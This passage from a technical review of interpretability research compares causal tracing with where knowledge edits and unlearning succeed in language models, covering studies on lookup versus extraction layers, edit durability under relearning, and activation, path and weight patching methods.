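| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B, ZSRE | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

On the first two rows any reasonable choice of layer does well, as in the earlier experiment. The choice can matter much more on WikiBio, where the new text can be a long statement about a person, and there the traced layer did clearly worse than the best single layer. Datta and colleagues picked that best layer using the test results, which gave it an advantage, but a layer chosen on a separate tenth of the data usually did nearly as well. They also propose using gradients to choose the layer, by measuring how closely the weight changes that would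 favour the old answer align with those that would favour the new one at each layer. This mostly beat tracing, though its average advantage in overall score on GPT-2 XL was only about 2%.

Tracing still did better than chance. On ZSRE, Datta and colleagues compared the traced layer with the average of three randomly chosen layers:

| Model | Random layers | Layer selected by tracing | Layer selected by gradients |
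|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

These overall scores combine the edit's success with its effects on rephrased, related and unrelated questions. Three random layers on one dataset are a weak control, and any layer drawn from near the end of the network would lower the random average. In Gemma3-12B, the layers chosen by tracing scored higher overall because editing them disturbed unrelated facts less, but the random layers did better on rephrased questions (0.769 against 0.704).

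The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. Many projects that edit by fine-tuning adopted the sites that ROME and similar methods use. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that this practice had no theoretical or empirical support, and that a second inherited practice had made fine-tuning look worse than it is. Earlier work trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Making several passes over all the facts instead, as in ordinary training, raised one fine-tuning method's success rate on 1,000 ZSRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

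Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned 160 sites in LLaMA-3-8B, one at a time. Each of the model's 32 layers had five sites: the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP part, and each of two MLP matrices. They ran the same kind of sweep in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly every site gave almost perfect success on the edited questions, but the sites differed in their side effects and in how well the edit carried over to paraphrases. Edits to early layers, roughly 3 to 8, carried over best, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General abilities such as arithmetic and translation survived best after edits to single MLP matrices in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized general abilities and chose an MLP matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B, the whole of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and an MLP matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who cared more about paraphrases could reasonably have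 chosen other sites.

The sweep extends the ceiling to a different editing method and larger models. It included no new tracing results, so it cannot show how tracing compares with each site. But it shows that the best place to edit depends on what the edit should achieve.

### Tracing and editing in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models fill in masked tokens over several steps and can use text on both sides of a gap, whereas the models discussed so far predict tokens one at a time from left to right. Causal tracing and ROME were developed for left-to-right models, so it was unclear whether the same sites would matter in masked diffusion models. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing effects again peaked in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, but the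 peaks were weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models.

Park and Jo then used MEMIT to edit every group of four consecutive layers and compared edit success across layers with the tracing effects. The rank correlation was .98 in LLaDA and .33 in Dream. The tracing results in Dream seem sound, because two other localization methods agreed closely with them (.98 for both). Tracing effects in Dream fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working over a much broader range. Edit success was high and flat across that range, which left little variation for tracing to predict, so the ceiling may partly explain the low correlation here too.

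The correlation of .98 is compatible with the earlier result on individual facts, because it compares averages across layers, as Meng and colleagues did, and the tracing and editing experiments used different sets of facts. Neighbouring groups share three of their four layers, so both profiles change gradually and contain fewer independent comparisons than there are groups. Together, the two figures show that tracing can match the editing profile closely in one model and poorly in another. Finding out which case applies requires running the editing sweep, which already identifies the layers to edit.

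Park and Jo chose their layers this way. In LLaMA-3-8B, one of the left-to-right models they used for comparison, MEMIT worked best at layers 1 to 4. Yang and colleagues had chosen layer 22 for fine-tuning the same model. The two teams used different criteria as well as different methods, but they could hardly have picked both locations from a single tracing profile.

The finding about token position held up better in three other diffusion models. Edits at the last subject token succeeded 91 to 96% of the time, compared with 62 to 68% at the first. The exception was the smallest model, DiffuGPT-m, where tracing peaked at the first subject token but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, slightly less often than at the first token after the subject (65%).

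*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better agreement between tracing and editing in models that take spoken questions. It found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. The first word of the subject was the better editing target in the audio encoder, and the last word was better in the language model, both in line with the tracing results. This agreement is again between averages over a few configurations, so it does not show that tracing predicts where to edit an individual fact.

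In a model that takes images and text, the choice of layers mattered less. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers of Gemma3 with editing the layers that tracing selected. Editing the traced layers raised success on the edited question only from 94.8% to 95.2%. It raised the score on a finer test of generalization from 70.9% to 75.0%, but lowered the score on the matching test of whether other knowledge stayed intact from 19.8% to 17.4%.

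Editing projects still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the range of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with rules that a model can express as a formula, a description or a worked instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions traced to layers 2 to 4 and instances to layers 13 to 15, so the method edits the two groups separately. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but it directly tests eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 CounterFact records as well, which allows a comparison between sites that a trace alone cannot provide.

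### Analysing the model after an edit

Cao and colleagues propose using localization to find what a successful edit changed inside a model, rather than where the original model recalls a fact. For each layer, they estimate how much attention and the MLP each contribute to the log-probability of an answer, then subtract the contribution before the edit from the one after it. They do this for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and a method that supplies the new fact in the prompt.

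In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the added support for the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together reduced support for the old one. ROME changes an MLP matrix in layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, so the weights it changes and the components that then promote the new answer are separate things to locate, in different places. We would also expect this from Meng and colleagues' account of recall, in which later attention layers copy information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The finding therefore doesn't show that tracing was wrong about the original model.

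Cao and colleagues used the result to choose where to steer, which means changing activations during a run without changing the weights. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, steering over layers 15 to 40 scored 0.96 on average, and ROME scored 0.62. Much of that gap comes from two tests that challenge the edited fact or cast doubt on it. ROME scored 0.36 and 0.07 on these tests, while steering scored 1.00 on both. The difference was smaller on ordinary paraphrases, where steering scored 0.93 and ROME scored 0.80. On a second dataset, which tests the consequences of an edit, ROME scored 0.50 in LLaMA2-7B and steering scored 0.42.

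SAKE, an earlier steering method that acts only on the last layer, is a closer comparison. It scored 0.93 on the same CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL. The new method changes the form of the steering as well as the layers, so the gain of 0.03 can't be attributed to location alone. The best range of layers also varied with the model and dataset. The analysis is observational, since it divides the model's output into contributions without intervening on the components. It also requires an edit that has already succeeded, so it can suggest where to intervene later but not where to make the first edit.

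## The view that the right kind of localization does help

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed, but Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that another way of locating facts is a better guide. They use the term "output tracing" for causal tracing and other methods that score components only by their effect on the model's final output. In their view, these methods mostly find the components that turn information into an answer, whereas a durable edit has to change the components that look the information up.

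Guo and colleagues published the paper at ICML in July 2025. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to its assumptions.

### Looking a fact up and extracting it

The argument builds on two 2023 studies of factual recall, one by Geva and colleagues and one by Nanda and colleagues. In their account, when a model processes an athlete's name, early MLP layers add the athlete's attributes, including the sport, to the vector at that position. This stage is called fact lookup. In the next stage, attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLP layers move the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

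Suppose someone trains only the extraction components until the model stops completing "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of" with "basketball". The lookup layers still write "basketball" into the vector at his name. A multiple-choice question may use extraction components that the training didn't change, and a little retraining might repair the ones it did. But if the lookup layers no longer supply the sport, neither a multiple-choice question nor a little retraining should bring it back.

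Guo and colleagues expect output tracing to favour extraction components over lookup components, because many facts share the same extraction components, which act directly on the logits, while lookup is spread thinly across MLP layers. Meng and colleagues had instead argued from causal tracing that middle MLP layers recall facts. However, they relied on effects at the subject's last token, whereas Guo and colleagues ranked whole components.

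### How they found the lookup layers

For one dataset, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. Probe accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and over layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They treated the MLP layers in these ranges as the lookup layers. They also found attention heads beyond layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport, but left them out because the earlier studies had attributed most of the lookup to MLP layers.

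The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so Guo and colleagues used two rounds of path patching, which patches a single connection between components. In the first round, they looked for attention heads and MLP layers that directly affected the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, and treated these as the extraction components. In the second round, they patched the connections from MLP layers to the extraction components and selected the layers whose patched connections changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

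The probes provide only correlational evidence. Path patching is causal, but like output tracing, it measures an effect on the final output. The difference here is that path patching counts only the effect that passes through the extraction components. For both the probes and path patching, a person had to decide what counted as a steep rise or a large effect, and which kinds of component to consider.

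### The edits and the controls

Guo and colleagues ran several tasks on all three models:

- They gave 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes one of the two wrong sports.
- They changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf.
- They gave 16 or 64 CounterFact facts a false answer, using only facts for which the model had assigned the right answer a probability above 50%. In a variant, they edited 64 facts in four successive batches of 16.
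- They trained the model to forget one sport without supplying a replacement.

For the edits, they fine-tuned the selected components to minimize

L = λ₁L(injection) + λ₂L(retain) + λ₃L(general text).

The first term rewards the new answer, the second preserves the dataset's other facts, and the third preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. Everything outside the selected components stayed frozen, so the comparisons differed mainly in what the training could change:

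| Components trained | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | Fixed budget |
| Components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching | Same budget |
| Random components | Same budget |
| Random MLPs | Same budget |
| All MLPs | Larger |
| Whole model | All parameters |

Attribution patching is a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. Guo and colleagues also tested versions of both tracing methods restricted to MLPs. The random MLPs are an especially useful control, since the lookup layers could do well merely because they are MLPs.

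The lookup set for 16 CounterFact facts contained about 1.13 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. The study therefore compares broad regions of a model and does not show that anyone has found the few weights that hold a fact.

### Robustness as the measure of an edit

All the choices of components did about equally well on the prompt format used in training. Guo and colleagues expected this, because training directly optimizes performance on that format. They were more interested in robustness, meaning whether an edit still holds when someone asks in a different format or tries to retrain the old answer into the model.

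The clearest result came from multiple-choice questions about individual athletes, where models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts. They did best on paraphrases too, except in the batched variant, where they did not beat edits to random components. When Guo and colleagues edited a whole sport, most choices of where to edit performed about equally well, and the lookup layers had only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

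In the unlearning task, the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often it still gave the correct sport for these athletes, along with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Components trained | Training prompt (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
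| Lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

The attribution patching row illustrates the problem with judging an edit by its training prompt. The model never gave the right sport on that prompt, yet it chose the right option on 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers worked much better than training the components found by causal tracing, but training the whole model achieved nearly nine tenths of that improvement. The table is therefore stronger evidence against training the traced components than for needing to find the lookup layers.

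The random components are a poor control in this task because the model still named basketball 95% of the time on the training prompt. It had barely unlearned anything, so we can't use its multiple-choice score to judge whether unlearning at random locations is robust. The learning rate may be one reason. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model. For the random components, they used the rate chosen for causal tracing.

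Guessing among four sports would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.110 means the model chose basketball less often than a guesser would. It may have learned to avoid that answer rather than lost the information about each athlete.

### Retraining the forgotten answers

To test whether the old facts were still in the model, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The two halves have no facts in common, so an improvement on the second half suggests that retraining restored access to facts the model still held. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

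Only the task with individual athletes gave informative results. When every athlete in the edited set plays basketball, a model can learn from half of them to answer "basketball" for the rest, and every edited model regained full accuracy. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the models differed little. Even on the individual-athlete task, editing the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs was competitive with editing the lookup layers. The results show that edits to the traced components were easy to undo, but they give little reason to prefer the lookup layers to an untargeted choice.

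How much retraining recovers also depends on the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material almost fully restored it after about 24 steps, while text resembling the test questions had a much weaker effect. Comparing sets of components is still fair if they all receive the same retraining, but a figure such as 20% does not measure how much of a fact remains in the weights.

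Guo and colleagues also tried to recover the answers by optimizing a few vectors at the end of the prompt, without changing the weights. This mostly failed for every edit, except on Gemma-2-9B with individual athletes. There, accuracy rose above 60% after edits based on output tracing but stayed below 40% after edits to the lookup layers, all MLPs or the whole model. Here too, untargeted training resisted recovery about as well as training the lookup layers.

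### What probes found inside the edited models

Guo and colleagues trained new probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits based on output tracing, the probes still recovered the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. After lookup edits, they recovered the original sport less well and began to recover the new one at earlier layers.

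The location of the edits explains part of this contrast. Changing the weights of layer 20 cannot alter the activations at layer 8, so a probe at layer 8 will give the same results as before. In Gemma-7B, output tracing tended to select later MLP layers, so we would expect high probe accuracy in its early layers even if the edit worked perfectly from layer 20 onwards.

The observation still matters for the argument about durability, because later components may still be able to use information that remains in early layers. But the advantage of training the lookup layers varied by model. It was clear in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, while in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs gave results comparable to training the lookup layers.

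### Whether output tracing really finds extraction

Guo and colleagues explain the weakness of output tracing by saying that it targets extraction. Their own counts support this for attribution patching more than for causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, each method selected the following share of the parameters in each group:

| Method | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
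| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

Causal tracing selected a larger share of the lookup parameters than of the extraction parameters. The parameter counts fit the dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the only model in which causal tracing highlighted lookup layers for CounterFact, so the overlap was probably smaller in the other two models.

Guo and colleagues then trained masks that set about 6 million weights to zero, to see which weights each method would change if the edits were the same size. The causal tracing mask removed 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights, 0.13% of the lookup weights and 0.11% of the extraction head weights. These differences are too small to show that causal tracing mainly disrupts extraction. The masks do help answer another objection, that lookup edits were more robust only because they changed more weights. When the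 number of masked weights was equal, masks on the lookup layers still carried over better to multiple-choice questions, though the results did not differ significantly on CounterFact paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

### Why this need not contradict the earlier finding

Both sets of results can be right because the two studies tested different things. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success fact by fact. Guo and colleagues chose one set of lookup layers for a whole group of facts and tested whether the new answers persisted under other question formats and after retraining.

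The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Guo and colleagues' edits succeeded on the original prompt almost everywhere they were made, just as ROME edits had succeeded at nearly every layer. Training the components chosen by output tracing was often no better than training the whole model. Guo and colleagues cite this as confirming the doubts about causal tracing, and reject only the broader conclusion that localization cannot help with editing.

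Their result shows that a test based on immediate success can miss large differences in durability. It doesn't show that fact lookup would pass the test that causal tracing failed, because they did not check whether stronger lookup scores for individual facts correlate with more durable edits.

### Later evidence on durable edits

Later work supports using robustness as a measure. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the old answer, such as a summary of its Wikipedia article, before the question. After editing with any of three methods, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to every original prompt but often reverted to the old one when this text came first. It reverted 55% of the time with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit, a newer method. The test cases were selected for being prone to this problem, so these rates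 do not estimate how often ordinary edits fail.

The same study suggests that changing early MLP layers may not be enough. ROME and MEMIT both edit MLP weights, but Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer to attention heads in later layers. They found little build-up of the old answer at the subject's last token in earlier layers. If the later heads carry the original fact themselves, they may still be able to supply it after an edit at the lookup stage.

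Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide more direct evidence that such edits leave the old fact in place. They trained a single mask to undo many different edits by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, zeroing 10% of that layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of edits the mask had not been trained on. The mask could not have memorized these answers, so the rest of the model must still have held them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT write an exaggerated signal that draws the attention of later layers and suppresses the old fact.

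These findings narrow the case for lookup layers but are compatible with it. ROME changes one matrix and MEMIT a few, whereas Guo and colleagues trained MLPs across the whole lookup range while also training the model to retain other facts. A small edit in the right region may only override a fact without disrupting its source, as a broader edit might. Applying the same reversal tests to lookup edits would help settle this.

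### Whether other models look facts up in the same place

The case also depends on facts having one main source in the early MLP layers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied facts that models learned during fine-tuning, such as which actors starred together in invented films. As a model processed a prompt, they swapped in the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions and kept the original weights elsewhere.

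They found that a model could retrieve a new fact in two ways. It could add the information when it processed the first actor's name, which resembles fact lookup, or recall it at the end of the prompt using MLPs in the final layers. In some cases either route was enough by itself. Swapping in the fine-tuned weights everywhere except at these two positions left accuracy near zero. Late recall was stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the kinds of model that much of the two-stage account was based on.

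For facts like these, editing the early MLP layers could leave a second source intact. Nief and colleagues mainly studied facts learned through fine-tuning on templated text, while Guo and colleagues edited facts learned in the models' original training, which may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to test for late recall before assuming that the early layers are the only source.

The type of component that matters may also vary across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, in line with the usual account, but that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A rule that considers only MLPs could therefore miss much of the lookup stage in those models. Guo and colleagues tested only Gemma and Llama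 models, and saw signs that attention might contribute in them too.

Results also conflict on whether early layers are safe to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that causal tracing in Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 peaked in the early MLP layers at the subject's last token, but editing those layers badly damaged general abilities, so the method edits middle layers instead. In *GROM* (2026), another unlearning method, editing the first few layers also destroyed the model's usefulness. Guo and colleagues saw no such damage on MMLU when they unlearned basketball. Their lookup range began at layer 2, and their training included terms for preserving other facts and ordinary text, so the difference could come from the exact layers or the training.

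Some newer projects still test separately whether a location has a causal effect and whether it is a good place to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes knowledge of people's identities from models that process images and text, combines causal tracing with weight transplants between models and a measure of interference with knowledge the model should keep. The MLP layers chosen this way were important for removing the target identities selectively. This supports using more than output effects to choose a location, though the task differs from the one Guo and colleagues studied.

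## Whether a high-effect component computes information or carries it

To edit the layers that look up a fact, researchers must distinguish them from components that only pass the fact on. A computing component uses its own weights to turn its input into new information that the behaviour needs, while a carrier holds or passes on information that another part of the model produced. Activation patching alone cannot tell the two apart. Nief and colleagues explain that a patch overwrites everything that had flowed into the patched activation, so the result is the same whether a component extracted the information itself or received it from another part of the model.

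### Three sites with the same effect

Consider an invented model that answers "The Colosseum is in" at the last token of the prompt:

1. An attention head copies a vector identifying the landmark to the last position.
2. An MLP layer there turns the vector for "Colosseum" into one for "Rome", and the vector for "Louvre" into one for "Paris".
3. The residual stream carries the result to the end of the model, where only the city vectors affect the logits.

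Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 10 on the Colosseum prompt and −10 on the Louvre prompt. Denoising then gives these results:

| Patched site | What the patch inserts | What the model does next | Logit difference | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's output | "Colosseum" | The MLP turns it into "Rome" | 10 | 1 |
| MLP's output | "Rome" | The residual stream carries it on | 10 | 1 |
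| Residual stream after the MLP | "Colosseum" and "Rome" | The logits reflect "Rome" | 10 | 1 |

Noising also gives an effect of 1 at every site, because inserting the Louvre value at any of them changes the answer to "Paris". More prompts or a better metric would not distinguish the three sites, since the answer depends on all of them. But only the MLP's weights contain the mapping from landmarks to cities. The head would copy the name of any landmark, including one that the weights don't map to a city.

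### What a patched activation already contains

In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring a neuron's output brings back the answer even without restoring the attention head that supplies the neuron with "Nobel". This works because an activation from a clean run already reflects the clean outputs of every component before it.

In this circuit, the neuron combines "Nobel" with "Peace". But if a later component only copied the neuron's output toward the logits, restoring the copy would recover the prediction "Prize" just as well.

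Corrupting one word at a time shows which words each component's output depends on. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output recovers the answer because "Peace" is still in place. If it replaces only "Peace", the head's output is the same in both runs, so restoring it has no effect. Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer in both cases. The head's output therefore depends only on "Nobel", while the neuron's depends on both words, so the model must combine them somewhere after the head and no later than the neuron.

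Comparing noising with denoising can also reveal that a combination takes place. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it, which amounts to:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

With random words as the corrupted prompt, the interaction is 1 − 0 = 1 for the head and 1 − 1 = 0 for the neuron. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero whenever the effects of the component and of the information that bypasses it add up. A non-zero value therefore shows that some later part of the model combines them in some way other than adding them, but it doesn't show which part. A value of zero is less informative, because the interaction is zero at all three sites in the landmark model even though the MLP computes the answer.

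Interactions can be large in real models. The rank correlation between noising and denoising effects across GPT-2 medium's attention heads was only 0.15 on a task that required supplying the right name after sentences about two people. The correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

### Patching outputs and single connections

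A simple improvement is to patch what a component adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a high effect there is weak evidence about the layer just before it. If the landmark model had an extra layer that added nothing, patching the residual stream after that layer would give an effect of 1, while patching the layer's own output would give 0. But the head and the MLP would still both score 1.

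Path patching goes further and tests a single connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test the connection from one attention head to a later component, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
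2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output taken from the other version. Hold all other attention heads at their original values so that the change cannot travel through them, and record the input that reaches the later component.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the head intact, but give the later component the recorded input. Let the layers after it compute as usual, and measure the change in the answer.

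The MLP layers between the two components recompute normally in the second step, so this version counts routes through them as direct.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. In the landmark model, let h be the head and m the MLP. The final vector at the last position is then

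h(x₁) + m(h(x₂)),

where x₁ feeds the head's direct route to the logits and x₂ feeds its route through the MLP. In an ordinary run, x₁ and x₂ are the same prompt. Setting only x₂ to the Colosseum prompt gives an effect of 1, and setting only x₁ to it gives 0. The head therefore affects the answer only through the MLP. This rules out the possibility that the head supplies the answer directly and the MLP merely amplifies it, which Heimersheim and Nanda note would look identical under ordinary patching.

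Path patching still does not show what the last MLP does with its input. In an early-lookup model, an earlier MLP layer could find the city while processing the landmark's name. The head would then copy the city to the last position in a form that does not affect the logits, and the last MLP would only translate it into a form that does. Path patching from the head onwards would give the same results for this model as for one whose last MLP looks up the city itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that localization identifies the parts of a network that matter but "does not consider what computations they perform".

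However, it can show that a simple account of what a component receives is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model without MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head finds what followed the first "N" and raises the probability of "athan". One hypothesis was that the information these heads copy comes straight from the input token. It explained 64.1% of their effect, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the heads do not matter and 100% is a perfect match on every example. Allowing the token to arrive through first-layer heads as well raised the figure to 86.2%, so even these copying heads pass on partly processed information.

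### Comparing a component's input and output

Decoding a component's input and output can help tell the two landmark models apart. If a decoder finds "Rome" in the last MLP's output but not in its input, the MLP probably looked up the city. If "Rome" is already in the input, an earlier component did.

A linear decoder trained on vectors for 50 landmarks can learn which ones are in Rome even if the vectors contain only the landmarks' identities. Researchers therefore need to test the decoder on landmarks outside its training set to check that it isn't doing the lookup itself. They also need an intervention to show that later layers use the decoded information.

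For an attention head, researchers can also test the weights directly. Wang and colleagues found three heads with large direct effects on the choice between "Mary" and "John", and suspected that the heads copy names. They passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices, which determine what the head writes when it attends to a token. The original name was among the five tokens the output favoured most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that these heads carry names from elsewhere in the prompt.

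Carefully chosen donor prompts offer a causal way to find out what a site contains. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models a rule such as answering "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. If the donor prompt has a smaller number, both the outcome of the test and the answer change, so a successful patch could have transferred either. They therefore added donors with the rule reversed, which separate the two. The table shows how often patches from these donors changed the answer of Gemma-3-4B from "dog" to "cat", using the residual stream at the last token:

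| Donor with the reversed rule | Layers 20 to 22 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Number above 5, so the donor's answer is "cat" | 0% | 99% |
| Number not above 5, so the donor's answer is "dog" | 97–100% | 0% |

Patching the last token at layers up to 22 made the model apply its own rule to the outcome of the donor's test. Patching it from layer 23 onward made the model give the donor's answer. The last token thus held the test outcome in the earlier layers and the answer in the later ones. This shows at which layer the content changed but not which component changed it, because attention could have copied the answer from another position.

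Thavarasa and Sukumar also conclude that the model performs the test at the number's own position, around layers 14 and 15, and later moves the outcome to the last token. Patching the number's position changed the answer 83% of the time at layer 14 and never by layer 20, so by then the last token no longer depended on that position. But the patch replaces the digit along with anything the model has computed about it, so the effect alone cannot show whether the position held the outcome of the test or only the digit.

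### Freezing other parts of the model

Researchers can also patch one component while holding others fixed, as Meng and colleagues did when they restored the residual stream but kept the MLP outputs at their noisy values. In the landmark model, patching the head has no effect if the MLP's output is held at its Louvre value, but patching the MLP still has an effect of 1 if the head's output is held at its Louvre value. So the head depends on the MLP to influence the answer, but the MLP doesn't need the head to do so.

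In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer at the last token of factual prompts. When they patched from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival into "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place. Across 500 pairs of prompts, freezing the late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs removed 82% of the effect, measured by the squared change in the logit difference. Most of the effect therefore reached the answer through later layers instead of travelling unchanged along the residual stream.

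By varying the donors, they also found what kind of information the first MLP layer supplies. The layer's effect was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and relation, 0.172 when it had the same subject, and 0.081 when it had the same relation. The layer's output at that position therefore mostly concerns the relation, such as "is owned by". These results do not show whether the later layers compute with the information or only translate it. In the early-lookup model, freezing the last MLP would also remove the head's whole effect.

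Guo, Du and Chen propose classifying components by whether swapping in wrong content or deleting the content does more damage. They describe a component as transporting content if the swap does more damage, and as a substrate that the computation relies on if deletion does. For the first MLP layer, swapping did 2.31 times as much damage as deletion.

This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between components that carry information and components that compute it. In the landmark model, inserting the Louvre value at either the head or the MLP changes the logit difference from 10 to −10. Deleting either output changes it from 10 to 0, if the MLP outputs nothing when it receives nothing. At both sites, the squared change is 400 for the swap and 100 for the deletion. The method would therefore classify both components as transporting content, although only the MLP computes the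 city.

### Moving weights between models

A patched activation depends on both the component that produced it and everything before that component. Moving the component's weights into another model tests whether the component can produce the information from that model's own activations. Suppose a copy of the landmark model has an MLP that never learned any cities. Copying in the late residual stream from the trained model would supply "Rome", and so would copying in the trained MLP's weights, but copying in the head's weights would not.

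Sun and colleagues call this weight patching and use it to study what training adds to a model. They compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, mainly Llama-3.2-3B. Because the effect on a long response is hard to judge from a single token, they measure an internal state instead:

1. Run the trained model with and without an instruction, such as to write only in capital letters, and average the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position. This gives a direction that represents the instruction.
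2. Add the direction to the base model at different layers, and select the layer where it best restores the behaviour. The anchor score is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the direction.
3. Copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, and run it on an instructed prompt.
4. Calculate how much of the gap in anchor score the copied weights close:

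weight-patching effect = (score with copied weights − base score) / (trained score − base score)

For comparison, they also copied the component's activation from the trained model on the same prompt, and scored it in the same way.

Activation patching and weight patching selected largely different components. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching selected mainly attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching selected mainly neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced the trained model's performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying the early neurons' weights restored much more. The heads whose removal reduced performance also attended more to the instruction than the corresponding heads in the base model did. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction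 signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output.

They then traced which neurons supplied the 20 heads that ranked highest under activation patching. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged 35% across six instructions and was 54% for the best-matching head. The figures were similar in two larger models. This supports the proposed order from neurons to heads, but the two rankings are not independent, because the tracing also relies on the weight changes from training and on gradients of the anchor score.

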